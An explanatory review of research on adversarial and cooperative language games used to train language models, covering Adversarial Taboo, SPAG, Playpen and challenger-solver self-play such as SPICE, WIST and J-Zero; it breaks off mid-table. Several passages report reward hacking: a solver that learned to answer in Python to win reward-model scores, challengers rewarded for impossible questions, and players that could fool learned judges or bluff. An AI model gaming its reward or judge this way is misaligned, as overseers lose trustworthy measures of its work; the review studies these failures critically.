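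Each new strategy also faced only the opponent it was written to beat. For example, the results include no games between the fourth-stage defender and an attacker that went back to direct questions. They therefore don't show whether the improvements accumulate or whether each side only counters the other's latest strategy.

### Chatbots as defenders

In a second set of experiments, the defender was a chatbot that could reply freely. Yao and colleagues used two: DialoGPT, which is built on the language model GPT-2, and ConceptFlow, which uses ConceptNet to follow the topic of a conversation. There were 567 target words, again with five games each. In the simplest attack, only the opening post was chosen to lead towards the target. In the stronger attacks, the attacker picked real posts from the discussion site Reddit throughout the game, by one of three methods:

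- It chose posts to which a Reddit user had replied with the target word.
- It used a classifier trained on Reddit conversations to predict which posts would draw out the word.
- It used the same kind of classifier, trained on the defender's own replies.

| Attacker's wins | ConceptFlow | ConceptFlow, able to guess | DialoGPT | DialoGPT, able to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening post only | 6.2% | – | 4.5% | – |
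| Posts whose real reply had the word | 37.0% | 32.9% | 29.3% | 28.8% |
| Classifier trained on Reddit | 29.5% | 23.3% | 29.6% | 27.9% |
| Classifier trained on the defender | 50.9% | 38.2% | 16.3% | 15.0% |

Most of the games ended in ties. The adaptive attack, which was trained on the defender's own replies, was the strongest against ConceptFlow but the weakest of the three guided attacks against DialoGPT. The researchers' explanation is that DialoGPT had learned from a wider range of text and gave more varied replies, so a limited sample of them was a poor guide to what it would say next. DialoGPT correctly guessed the target in fewer than 2% of games, so recognising what the attacker wanted contributed little to its resistance. Concrete words were easier to draw out of the chatbots than abstract ones.

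### Playing against people

Yao and colleagues also tested an attacker against people, using the method that selects posts whose real replies contained the target word. The attacker won 60% of 50 games against people who were unaware of the game and 46% of 50 against people who knew the rules. This seven-game difference could easily have arisen by chance in samples this small, although knowing the rules ought to help.

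In one of these wins, the target was "bull" and the attacker posted a series of remarks about basketball. The person replied at length about players and teams, eventually mentioned the Chicago Bulls by their short name, and lost. In another game, the target was "mile" and the posts were about cars. The person knew the rules, guessed "vehicle", and tied. The researchers found the attacker's posts reasonably fluent but less sensible as moves in a game. An attacker can evidently do well by keeping a knowledgeable person talking about the right subject, without much of the subtle concealment the game is supposed to require.

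### The benefits were a proposal

Besides search and customer service, the researchers hoped the game's skills would be useful in therapy, teaching and advertising, where a speaker may want to steer a conversation gently. They also hoped the skills would help stop people from leading chatbots into offensive remarks. They did not measure any of these benefits, and their experiments could not have shown them because no model learned from the games it played.

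### A judge that passes nonsense

The judge needs only a list of word forms to check whether the defender has said the target word, but fluency and relevance are much harder to check. To measure fluency, Yao and colleagues used a GPT-2 model further trained on Reddit, and accepted a sentence as fluent if its perplexity was below 35, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 35 equally likely words. For relevance, they trained a BERT model to distinguish real replies from replies taken at random from other conversations, and accepted a sentence as relevant if it scored above 0.4.

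Some very odd sentences were accepted. In a published game with the target word "comedy", the defender lost by saying, "This has the mentality that comedy movies invented." The defender was barely making sense, so it is hard to say that the attacker outwitted it.

Later research suggests that such errors were to be expected. *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) used a larger GPT-2 to score 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles. Most of those shorter than 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, although there was nothing wrong with them. Repeating a passage's last five tokens three more times made it worse to read but cut the average perplexity from 412 to 22. The Taboo judge had been trained on Reddit and probably gave short, chatty sentences lower perplexities, so these figures don't apply to it exactly. A fixed perplexity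 limit would still tend to favour repetitive text over short, unusual remarks, which a good player may need to make.

The relevance check had a similar weakness. *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (2020) tested another BERT model trained with random replies as its negative examples. The model was 88.29% accurate at separating good replies from random ones, but only 66.75% accurate when people had written the irrelevant replies to mislead it, on a test where guessing would score 50%. It also accepted 60% of good replies after their word order was reversed. *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation* (2021) suggests that random replies are usually off topic, so a model trained on them learns to check whether a reply is on topic but learns little about whether it makes sense. Adding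 misleading replies to the training data raised the 2020 model's accuracy on them to 92.65%.

These faults did limited damage in the first experiments because no player was training against the judge. Once a model learns from the judge's decisions, reward hacking becomes a risk, and an attacker could learn to win by confusing the defender instead of by giving subtle hints. Cheng and colleagues decided their games by word-matching rules alone, which are hard to fool but can't tell whether a conversation made sense. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 play the game to produce 9,000 new conversations, and also checked them with rules. A modern language model could judge whether a conversation made sense far better than the original pair of classifiers, but players could again manipulate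 the judge. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found such judges still vulnerable to text written to sway their verdicts.

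## Does self-play at word games improve a model's general language ability?

The players in Yao and colleagues' experiments did not learn from playing Adversarial Taboo. In 2024, Cheng and colleagues had two open models each play the game against itself and trained them on the results, a method they called SPAG (Self-Play of Adversarial language Games). The models' average scores on general tests rose by 3.4 and 2.5 points, but more than half of each gain came from imitating GPT-4's games and training on ordinary instruction data. Later experiments found similar gains from cooperative games.

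### How SPAG works

The inspiration was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing itself, without studying human games. Adversarial Taboo suits self-play because its target words can cover almost any topic and a program can decide who won.

The training runs as follows:

1. Take the 50,000 most frequent words in a large corpus of American English, leaving out function words such as "the".
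2. Have GPT-4 play one game against itself for each of the top 30,000 words, with a limit of three to eight turns.
3. Train the model to imitate the winners. It learns the attacker's lines from games the attacker won and the defender's lines from games the defender won, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. (The open models could not reliably follow the rules without this step.)
4. Freeze a copy of the model and have it play both roles, with a different prompt for each. It plays one game per word on the full list, with at most five turns.
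5. Decide each game with word-matching rules.
6. Train the model on the games that were won, mixing in ordinary instruction data.
7. Copy the updated model and repeat steps 4 to 6, for three rounds in all.

In SPAG, the defender loses the game if it guesses wrong, so the attacker can also win by misleading it, and an unsure defender has more reason to wait.

The winner of a game receives a reward of +1 and the loser −1, or both receive 0 if they tie. SPAG divides each player's reward among that player's utterances. Each utterance counts for 0.8 times as much as the player's next one, because Cheng and colleagues expected the last remarks before a guess or a mistake to matter most. In a three-turn win, the winner's utterances would earn about 0.26, 0.33 and 0.41. In a shorter game, each utterance gets a larger share, which encourages players to finish quickly.

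The attacker's part of the training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{attacker wins}}\Big[\sum_{t} \frac{\pi_\theta(u_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(u_t)}\,A_t \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}})\Big]$$

where u_t is the attacker's utterance in turn t, A_t is its share of the reward, and π_old is the frozen copy that played the games. The first term grows when the new model becomes more likely than the old copy to produce the winning lines. The second is the drift penalty, with β set to 0.2. Since each round starts with a fresh copy, the penalty limits how far the model moves in one round but doesn't tie it to the original model. The defender's part has the same form. A further term trains the model to imitate Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with responses, to preserve its general abilities.

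### Only the winners' lines count

Cheng and colleagues discarded the losers' lines because penalising them made training unstable and damaged the models' general language performance. A defender that says the target word therefore learns nothing directly from that mistake, but improves by training on what it said in the games it won.

They also assumed that two copies of the same model are evenly matched at every point in a game, which let them use each utterance's reward as its advantage over an average move. This assumption is rough, since a defender that has just been given a clear definition of the target word is about to win. These two simplifications make SPAG close to imitation learning, with the model copying its own successes. Although the scoring is zero-sum, the updates apply much less adversarial pressure than the min-max formula suggests.

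Attackers in the published games also conceal their aims less than one might expect. When the target word was "eclipse", a third-round attacker asked for examples of celestial events involving the sun or moon, and the defender mentioned a solar eclipse and lost. In another game, the attacker asked nearly the same question about sunlight three times until the defender guessed "rays". These are only a few examples, but they resemble the direct questions in the first stage of Yao and colleagues' experiments. As training went on, games took fewer turns and utterances became shorter.

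### How much did self-play add?

The tests were eight benchmarks covering general knowledge, hard reasoning puzzles, conversation, science, logic and common sense. The overall score is the geometric mean of the eight scores, which is the eighth root of their product. Equal proportional changes have equal weight, so an improvement from 25 to 26 on one benchmark raises the overall score more than an improvement from 75 to 76.

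| Overall score | LLaMA-2-7B | Baichuan-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.17 | 54.21 |
| Alpaca data alone, best of three passes | 50.82 | 53.68 |
| Imitation of GPT-4's games | 50.22 | 55.45 |
| Imitation, then Alpaca data | 51.20 | 55.80 |
| Imitation, then one round of self-play | 51.69 | 56.09 |
| Two rounds | 52.19 | 56.52 |
| Three rounds | 52.58 | 56.75 |

LLaMA-2 gained 3.41 points. Imitating GPT-4 contributed 1.05 of them, and ordinary fine-tuning on the Alpaca data added another 0.98. SPAG also trains on the Alpaca data, so subtracting both leaves 1.38 points for self-play, or about 40% of the gain. The same calculation for Baichuan leaves 0.95 of 2.54 points, or 37%.

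These figures may overstate the benefit of self-play, because SPAG mixes in the Alpaca data in all three rounds, while the comparison model may have gone through it only once. After one round, self-play was ahead by just 0.49 points for LLaMA-2 and 0.29 for Baichuan. But more Alpaca data would probably not have produced the later gains. When the researchers trained on Alpaca alone, LLaMA-2's score fell after the second pass and Baichuan's fell with every pass.

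The remaining gain is at least broad, since after three rounds LLaMA-2 beat the comparison model on all eight benchmarks and Baichuan beat it on seven. But Cheng and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, and some of their scores swing widely. LLaMA-2's score on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, was 45.80 before training, 35.17 after one pass through the Alpaca data and 44.17 after two. The model is very unlikely to have lost that much knowledge and then regained it from general instructions, so part of the swing probably reflects how it answered multiple-choice questions.

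Baichuan's MMLU score fell from 59.00 to 57.75 over the whole procedure. Self-play was probably not the main cause, because imitation had already lowered the score to 58.37, and the comparison model, which was trained without self-play, ended even lower at 57.45.

The starting point also matters because both models were pretrained but had no instruction training, so they were easy to improve. Simply prompting LLaMA-2 to reason step by step raised its overall score to 50.05, nearly as much as imitating GPT-4 did. The benefit of imitation also levelled off after about 5,000 games, which suggests that the model was mostly learning how to respond in a conversation. If it had been learning facts about the target words, the other 25,000 games should have helped more.

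### Does the game have to be adversarial?

Cheng and colleagues argue that the adversarial set-up matters, because LLaMA-2 did worse when they trained it on two non-adversarial games, Twenty Questions and Guess My City. In Twenty Questions, one player identifies an object by asking yes-or-no questions. In Guess My City, the player identifies a city and can also ask open-ended questions.

| | Adversarial Taboo | Twenty Questions | Guess My City |
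|---|---|---|---|
| Games to imitate | One for each of 30,000 words | 20,000, from an older dataset | 20,000, from an older dataset |
| Self-play games in the first round | One for each of 50,000 words | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Score after imitation | 50.22 | 46.43 | 49.46 |
| Score after one round of self-play | 51.69 | 47.79 | 48.78 |
| Gain from self-play | +1.47 | +1.36 | −0.68 |

Self-play at Twenty Questions, which has no adversary, improved the model almost as much as self-play at Taboo. Taboo's lead comes almost entirely from the imitation stage, when the model copied finished games and had no opponent. Part of that lead is due to a single benchmark, MMLU, where imitating Twenty Questions reduced the score to 36.93, a drop similar to the one after the first pass of Alpaca. Without that drop, the overall score for Twenty Questions would have been about 47.7 instead of 46.43.

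The training data also differed. Cheng and colleagues describe the imitation sets as equal in size, which may be roughly true of the usable games, since the set they released contains about 23,000. But in self-play, Taboo had five times as many games in each round and ran for three rounds instead of one. The range of topics differed even more. The keyword list for Twenty Questions contains 168 everyday objects, and the answers are mostly "yes" or "no", so the games offer far less language to learn from. The researchers blame a narrow range of topics for the poor result with Guess My City, and the same explanation could account for Taboo's advantage over both games.

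A fair test would use the same words and number of games and change only whether the players compete. The ordinary party version of Taboo would be a good control, but SPAG's experiments did not include it.

### Tests on newer models

No published study appears to have repeated SPAG's benchmark tests on a newer model. The closest is by Wang and colleagues, who reused the 23,000 released games, added 9,000 of their own, and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B. They also built a cooperative game where a speaker and a listener see the same list of objects. Each turn, the speaker names one feature of a secret target, such as "circle", and both earn more if the listener identifies it quickly. To do well, the speaker has to anticipate how the listener will interpret each clue.

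They tested the models on seven tasks from γ-Bench, a set of strategic games such as bidding in an auction or dividing treasure among pirates.

| Average on seven strategic games | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.5 | 57.7 |
| Imitation of Twenty Questions | 55.2 | 55.1 |
| Imitation of Adversarial Taboo | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| Imitation of the cooperative game | 56.5 | 58.5 |
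| Taboo, then standard reinforcement learning | 56.7 | 59.9 |
| Cooperative game, then standard reinforcement learning | 56.2 | 60.7 |
| Taboo, then reinforcement learning with foresight | 59.1 | 61.7 |
| Cooperative game, then reinforcement learning with foresight | 59.3 | 62.0 |

The first row is the average of the seven individual scores. The published averages are 51.90 and 51.49, but the second must be a mistake. It is about six points too low, which makes every gain for Qwen look that much larger than it was. With the corrected figure, imitating Taboo improved Qwen by only 0.3 points, and imitating Twenty Questions made it worse.

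The cooperative game matched or beat Taboo in five of the six comparisons, although it had fewer than half as many dialogues for imitation and a third as many for reinforcement learning. Adding foresight to the learning method helped most. With foresight, each player's update accounts for how its new strategy will affect what the other player learns next. This worked equally well with both games, so the benefit seems to come from modelling the other player, whether partner or opponent. However, γ-Bench tests strategic decisions, so these results don't show whether either game improves reading or general reasoning.

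*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured general reasoning, but its models played board and card games instead of word games. It trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B by self-play on two competitive games, noughts and crosses and a simplified poker, and on a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. The untrained model averaged 60.74 on seven mathematics and question-answering benchmarks. Training on poker raised this average to 61.38, Hanabi to 62.05, and noughts and crosses to 63.54.

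These differences are also fragile. Most of the gain from noughts and crosses came from three of the seven benchmarks. One of them, the AIME mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points to its score.

Yuan and colleagues found stronger evidence that the opponent should be learning too. The noughts-and-crosses model they trained against a fixed expert was better at that game than the self-play model but worse at Connect Four and Hanabi. The poker model trained this way scored zero in every game except poker. They call this strategic mode collapse, though zeros across such different games may also mean that the model had stopped producing legal moves.

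### Playpen and the cost of imitation

SPAG used a single game, while Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025) built *PLAYPEN*, a training environment with 15 dialogue games, most of them cooperative. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on seven, including the party version of Taboo, three forms of the word puzzle Wordle, and a game in which one player describes a picture made of text characters and another draws it. They kept the other eight for testing.

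They compared three ways of learning from the games:

- Imitation: the model copies successful games by many other models.
- Preference training: starting from the imitation model, it learns from pairs of good and bad examples and becomes more likely to produce the good one. The pairs were either whole dialogues or single turns.
- Reinforcement learning: the model plays each game eight times, and training favours the attempts that scored above the average of the eight.

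The game score is the percentage of games the model completed without breaking the rules, multiplied by the average quality of its play in those games. For example, the untrained model completed 54.53% of the unseen games with an average quality of 45.08, so its score was 24.58.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Trained games | Unseen games | General questions | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.39 | 24.58 | 41.86 | 76.88 |
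| Imitation | 40.11 | 22.53 | 29.95 | 67.25 |
| Imitation, then preferences (dialogues) | 32.33 | 19.50 | 26.57 | 68.39 |
| Imitation, then preferences (turns) | 33.29 | 20.96 | 28.97 | 70.76 |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.89 | 33.92 | 41.52 | 76.67 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 24.30 | 31.81 | 42.82 | 75.77 |

Imitation doubled the model's score on the trained games but made it worse at everything else in the table. Reinforcement learning improved the score on the trained games by less, but raised it by 9.3 points on unseen games. About two-thirds of that 9.3-point gain came from completing more games without breaking the rules, and the rest came from better play. Learning to follow the format of an unfamiliar game is useful, but it is a narrower skill than understanding language.

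Reinforcement learning left scores on the general benchmarks almost unchanged. The score for general questions fell by 0.34 points, and scores for grammar, reasoning and social understanding rose by 0.1 to 0.7. Horst and colleagues stress that the model lost none of its other skills, which is an advantage over imitation. But these results give little support to the claim that playing games makes a model better at language in general.

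Imitating successful games helped in SPAG but did harm here. SPAG's drift penalty may explain part of the difference. LLaMA-2 also had little instruction-following ability to lose because it had not yet been through instruction training, whereas Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was already good at following instructions and became worse. The same problem occurred in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1, where imitation raised the score on unseen games from 47.37 to 54.40 but lowered the score on general questions from 60.56 to 44.91. The team lacked the resources to try reinforcement learning at that size.

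### Skills often transfer in only one direction

If word games teach a general skill, training on one should help with others. Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games*, using Qwen3.5-4B and nine games from the collection that Playpen uses. They treated each role in a game as a separate task, for 15 tasks in total, and trained a separate copy of the model for each task to imitate 585 successful transcripts. They then tested every copy on every task, with a larger model playing the other role if there was one.

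Training on games about space and layout, such as exploring rooms or describing a grid, transferred best and often improved performance on purely verbal games. For some verbal tasks, it worked better than training on the task itself. The researchers suggest that exploration games teach planning, which many other games require.

Transfer often went only one way. Training on giving instructions for a drawing raised the score for describing a grid by 20 points, while training on describing a grid lowered the score for giving drawing instructions by 12.9. In cooperative Taboo, training on either role worsened performance in the other. A model trained to give clues scored 13.3 points lower at guessing, and one trained to guess scored 12.5 points lower at giving clues. SPAG assumes that one model can benefit from learning both roles of a similar game, and trains it on both together. Joint training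 may prevent this damage, but the Taboo result is a reason to measure the two roles separately.

The test set had only 20 games per task, so a single game could change a score by as much as five points. Momentè and colleagues checked their overall map of transfers by showing that it beat 1,000 random ones. But they had chosen the map to maximise the same scores, so it was almost certain to beat them. A new set of test games would have been a better check.

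The LM Playschool Challenge, a 2026 competition, provides a broader test. Entrants trained open models on dialogue games, and the organisers scored the models on general benchmarks and on hidden games, some from unfamiliar families. *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (Li, 2026) describes one entry in detail and lists the results for all eleven.

Li's entry was Qwen3.5-2B, trained first to imitate successful games and then to choose between good and bad moves at Wordle. Its score on hidden versions of the familiar games rose from 13.41 to 41.17. On unfamiliar games it rose only from 3.72 to 7.88, and more than 80% of that gain came from variants of Wordle. The average on general benchmarks barely changed, from 44.24 to 44.14, but individual scores changed greatly in both directions. The quality score on a set of hard reasoning tasks rose from 0 to 30.47, while the score for following instructions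 fell from 68.52 to 51.85.

The other entries followed a similar pattern. All four that started from the 2-billion-parameter model improved on unfamiliar games, while all seven that started from larger models got worse at them. On general benchmarks, four entries improved and seven declined, with an average change of about −0.2 points. Game training evidently helps a weak model take part in games it could barely play before, but these entries provide little sign that it helps a more capable model beyond the games it has practised.

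Li also obtained a rare measurement of noise. Because of software errors, two stages of training did not change the model, so three supposedly different versions were identical. Their game scores still ranged from 43.35 to 44.09. When Li repeated one stage of training, the two runs' averages on general benchmarks differed by 1.34 points, almost exactly the gain that remains for self-play in SPAG's LLaMA-2 results. Li's development tests used only 430 benchmark questions, far fewer than SPAG's, so SPAG's scores are probably less noisy, but a difference of about one point from a single run still needs repeating.

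### Better players, untested against attacks

SPAG did make the models better at Adversarial Taboo. Their win rate against GPT-4 rose with each round, and defenders from later rounds did better against SPAG attackers than those from earlier rounds. The test used 168 everyday words, counted a tie as half a win, and ignored games in which a model broke the rules. Within those limits, the results suggest that the defenders became more robust to the kind of opponent they had trained against.

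Even much stronger models have difficulty playing both roles well. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 won fairly often as a defender because it was good at working out the target word from clues, but it struggled as an attacker to anticipate what the defender would do.

Cheng and colleagues did not test their model on misleading inference examples, jailbreaks, prompt injections or any other adversarial input outside the game. Their benchmarks consist of ordinary questions, so higher scores are not evidence that the model has become harder to fool. They also warn that a model could learn to bluff or cheat to win, but did not check whether theirs had.

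## Can a model learn to understand text by answering another model's hardest questions?

SPAG confined its players to a single word game, but in a challenger and solver game the questions can be about anything. The challenger's reward depends on how well the solver does, so the challenger should ask harder questions as the solver improves, without people writing them. Since 2025, several teams have used such games to raise scores in mathematics, general reasoning and instruction-following, although their solvers rarely had to read anything longer than the question.

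### Two ways to pay the challenger

A challenger rewarded only when the solver fails can succeed by asking questions that have no answer. Given the sentence "The committee rejected every proposal but Anna's," it could ask a fair but tricky question, such as "Did the committee reject Anna's proposal?" But it's easier to ask "On what date did the committee meet?", which nobody can answer from the sentence, or to write nonsense. The reward trains the challenger to produce more questions like these, from which the solver learns nothing useful.

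*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a zero-sum reward of this kind. One model plays both roles, and a special prompt switches it to the challenger role. The solver writes several answers to each question, a separate reward model scores them, and the challenger's reward is the negative of their average score.

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, instead pay the challenger most when the solver succeeds half the time. If p is the solver's pass rate, the share of its answers that match the answer key, the reward is

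$$r_C = \exp\left(-\frac{\big(p(1-p) - 0.25\big)^2}{0.02}\right)$$

If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the variance of the solver's results is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. The variance is highest at a pass rate of 0.5, where it is 0.25, and it is 0.09 at pass rates of 0.1 and 0.9. For comparison, the zero-sum column below uses the same scoring.

| Solver's pass rate | Variance | Zero-sum reward | SPICE reward |
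|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | −0.1 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | −0.9 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.04 |

The zero-sum challenger gets the most reward for impossible questions, while SPICE's challenger gets almost none. SPICE's reward also suits how its solver learns. Training compares each answer's reward with the average for that question, so if all the answers are wrong, there is no difference to learn from. If half are right, the right ones score 0.5 above the average and the wrong ones 0.5 below. The average squared difference is p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of right answers, so the challenger gets the most reward for the questions that teach the solver most.

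Still, an even split doesn't prove that a question is valid, as R-Zero's growing share of invalid questions showed.

### Language Self-Play needed a second reward

Kuba and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and tested it on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions, with GPT-4o judging its responses against those of the untrained model. The untrained model wins, ties and loses equally often against itself, so the baseline is about 33%. Zero-sum self-play raised the win rate to 40.1%, and ordinary reinforcement learning on the Alpaca instructions raised it to 40.9%, or about six more wins than self-play. In this test, training on the model's own questions worked nearly as well as training on a ready-made dataset.

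But Kuba and colleagues found that the play sometimes degenerated into "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, for example, the solver learned to answer most questions in Python, even when code was clearly no help, because that earned high scores. They therefore added a quality reward that both players receive, so the game is no longer zero-sum. To set this reward, a frozen copy of the original model checks each exchange against seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the instruction is clear and whether the response is helpful. A drift penalty also discourages the challenger from writing meaningless text.

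With the quality reward, the win rate was 40.6%, hardly different from the zero-sum result. The difference was larger when training started from the model already trained on Alpaca. Zero-sum play lowered that model's win rate from 40.9% to 40.0%, while play with the quality reward raised it to 43.1%. The largest gain was on Vicuna, a conversational part of the benchmark, but performance fell on Koala, which consists of typical chatbot queries.

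None of the seven criteria covers whether the response is true. In one published exchange, the challenger asked for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a single scuba tank. In a neatly organised reply, the solver put the water pressure at that depth at about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level, when the correct figure is about 11 times. A judge that looks for clarity and helpfulness could easily miss this error.

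### SPICE takes its answers from documents

SPICE gets both its questions and its answer key from web documents. The training works as follows:

1. Draw a passage of up to 5,992 tokens from a collection of 20,000 documents, half of them mathematical and half general.
2. Show the passage to the model and have it write a question with an answer from the passage. The question is either multiple choice, with four options, or asks for a number, a formula or a short phrase.
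3. Reject badly formed questions, with a penalty of −0.1. The challenger can make up to 1,024 attempts per passage.
4. Give the same model a question without the passage, and sample eight answers.
5. Reward the challenger according to the variance, and give the solver 1 for each answer that matches the key.
6. Update the model on both roles, and repeat for 640 rounds.

Hiding the passage from the solver matters because both players are the same model. Without documents, the challenger could only ask about things the solver had also learned, and it would have to make up the answers. The documents give the challenger new material and answers that don't depend on what the model has learned.

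The automatic validity check only confirms that a question has the right format and that a program can read it. The prompt also tells the challenger to write questions that make sense on their own, never refer to "the text", solve each question itself, and reject multiple-choice questions that take fewer than three steps. Nothing in the training enforces these instructions, and Liu, Jin and colleagues don't report how many of the accepted questions were answerable or had a correct answer key.

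The challenger's questions changed during training. Given a passage about eclipses, it first asked for the diameter of the Moon. Later, it used the same passage to ask about an alien planet that has perfect eclipses and a moon and star the same size as ours. The solver was given the distance to the moon and asked for the distance to the star, which can be worked out by proportional reasoning. However, one of the four options was the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so a solver that recognised it could guess the answer without doing any geometry.

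Only the challenger practises reading, while the solver learns to answer from memory and by reasoning. Because the two roles share parameters, the challenger's practice may also make the model a better reader, but the experiments did not test this.

### SPICE's gains

The researchers trained four base models, which had no instruction training, and tested them on seven benchmarks in mathematics and four in general reasoning. They compared SPICE with R-Zero, a much larger fixed challenger (Qwen3-32B-Instruct), and Absolute Zero, a self-play system that writes coding problems and checks the answers by running the code.

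| Average of eleven benchmarks | Untrained | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Fixed larger challenger | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

Across the four models, SPICE raised scores by an average of 8.9 points in mathematics and 9.8 in general reasoning. Some of this gain came from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, OctoThinker-3B scored 3.5% before SPICE training, although guessing would score about 25%. It scored 26.8% afterward, evidently because it had learned to pick one of the options. This improvement accounts for about a fifth of the model's overall gain.

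For OctoThinker-8B, seven of SPICE's eleven scores match the best score among the other methods to the first decimal place. One of these matches is on MMLU-Pro, which has thousands of questions. Separate training runs would very rarely match this often, so the published results may contain errors.

### Does the challenger need to learn, and does it need documents?

Training with SPICE scored 1.9 to 4.2 points higher than training with the larger fixed challenger, which could also read the documents, so a challenger that learns alongside the solver seems to help. Similarly, when Liu, Jin and colleagues kept the model's own challenger role fixed, the solver improved more slowly than with full training. But for Qwen3-4B, training with the larger fixed challenger still gained 7.2 points, compared with 9.1 for SPICE, which suggests that a good supply of questions matters more than an opponent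 that adapts.

They also measured the two roles separately, using versions of the model from different points in training. The solver from round 200 answered 55% of that round's questions correctly but only 35% of the final challenger's. Later solvers answered up to 85% of the round-200 challenger's questions. Both roles changed as intended, although a rise in ambiguous questions could have contributed to the drop from 55% to 35%.

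Qwen3-4B scored 43.9 when trained with documents and 40.7 when trained without them, so the documents accounted for about 40% of the gain in that comparison. The solver improved most in the subjects it had answered questions about. Training on mathematical documents alone raised the mathematics average from 40.3 to 53.4, but the general average only from 27.9 to 29.8. Training on general documents alone raised the general average to 37.0 and the mathematics average to 44.4.

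The choice of reward made less difference. SPICE's variance reward scored 44.9, compared with 43.6 for R-Zero's reward and 41.4 for a simple rule that rewards any question the solver sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. The researchers report 40.7 for Absolute Zero's reward, which rises as the solver fails more often. However, all eleven benchmark scores behind that figure match those of the complete Absolute Zero system, which trains on code, so the systems compared seem to differ in much more than the reward. The 1.3-point lead over R-Zero's reward is also small, given that SPICE itself scored 44.9 in the main results and 43.9 in the test of documents.

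### WIST finds its documents on the web

A fixed collection of documents limits what the challenger can ask about. *WIST* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets the model gather its own documents. The model divides a subject such as mathematics into narrower and narrower topics, up to four levels deep. WIST checks new topics against Wikipedia titles to catch invented ones. It then searches the web for pages on the narrowest topics, filters and cleans them, and has a challenger write questions from them, much as in SPICE.

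WIST uses the results to decide where to search next. It counts a question as useful when the variance is at least 0.2, which means the solver got three, four or five of its eight answers right. Topics that have recently produced many useful questions are more likely to be chosen again. After 50 training steps, this method beat choosing topics at random.

| Average of eleven benchmarks | Untrained | R-Zero | SPICE | WIST |
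|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.3 | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.1 | 45.5 | 46.0 | 46.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 13.2 | 22.5 | 25.2 | 24.5 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 22.9 | 30.6 | 31.4 | 32.6 |

WIST did best on three of the four models. Its developers suspect that noisy web pages did more harm to the exception, OctoThinker-3B, because it is smaller. They also used WIST to train models on medicine, which raised Qwen3-8B's average on three medical exams by 14.79 points, but Qwen3-4B's by only 1.77. Training on physics raised Qwen3-4B's score on a physics test from 4.73 to 10.01 out of 100.

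In these results, SPICE's gains over the untrained models were broadly similar to those in its original paper, but its average lead over R-Zero shrank from 3.8 points to 1.3. The team that reran SPICE had a competing method and gave it only mathematical documents, which may have held it back. Even so, questions grounded in documents may have a smaller advantage than the original results suggest.

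### J-Zero trains the judge

Document-based answer keys work for questions with one short answer, but not for scoring essays or advice. For these open-ended tasks, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) use a reward model as the judge in *J-Zero* and train it alongside the challenger and the solver. They argue that a fixed judge limits the solver, because once the solver improves enough that the judge can't tell its better answers from its worse ones, the scores stop being informative.

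The judge can't simply learn from its own verdicts, since that would reinforce its mistakes. J-Zero trains it instead on pairs of answers where one should be better because of how the model produced it:

- The solver's answer should beat the challenger's answer to the same task, because only the solver has trained to answer.
- An answer that the model builds by splitting a task into parts and solving each one should beat an answer it writes in a single attempt.

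For a better answer y⁺ and a worse one y⁻ to task x, the judge J minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(J(x, y^+) - J(x, y^-)\big)$$

where σ turns the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 that y⁺ is better, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training therefore widens the gap in favour of the answer that should be better.

Chu, Jeon and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to check these assumptions. Claude rated the solver's answer above the challenger's in 87.9% of comparisons in the first round and about 66% in later rounds. The assumption about splitting tasks was wrong at first. Claude rated the assembled answer higher only 21.1% of the time in round one, so most of those pairs trained the judge to prefer the worse answer. The figure passed 50% in round four and later reached 70 to 80%, as the solver got better at the separate parts.

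J-Zero's challenger still gets a higher reward when the judge gives the solver low scores, so it again has an incentive to ask impossible questions. A format check and a penalty for repetition rule out some bad tasks. The solver also trains only on the tasks where its scores vary most, so a task that gets eight equally poor answers is unlikely to be used.

| Qwen3-4B | Untrained | R-Zero | J-Zero, fixed judge | J-Zero |
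|---|---|---|---|---|
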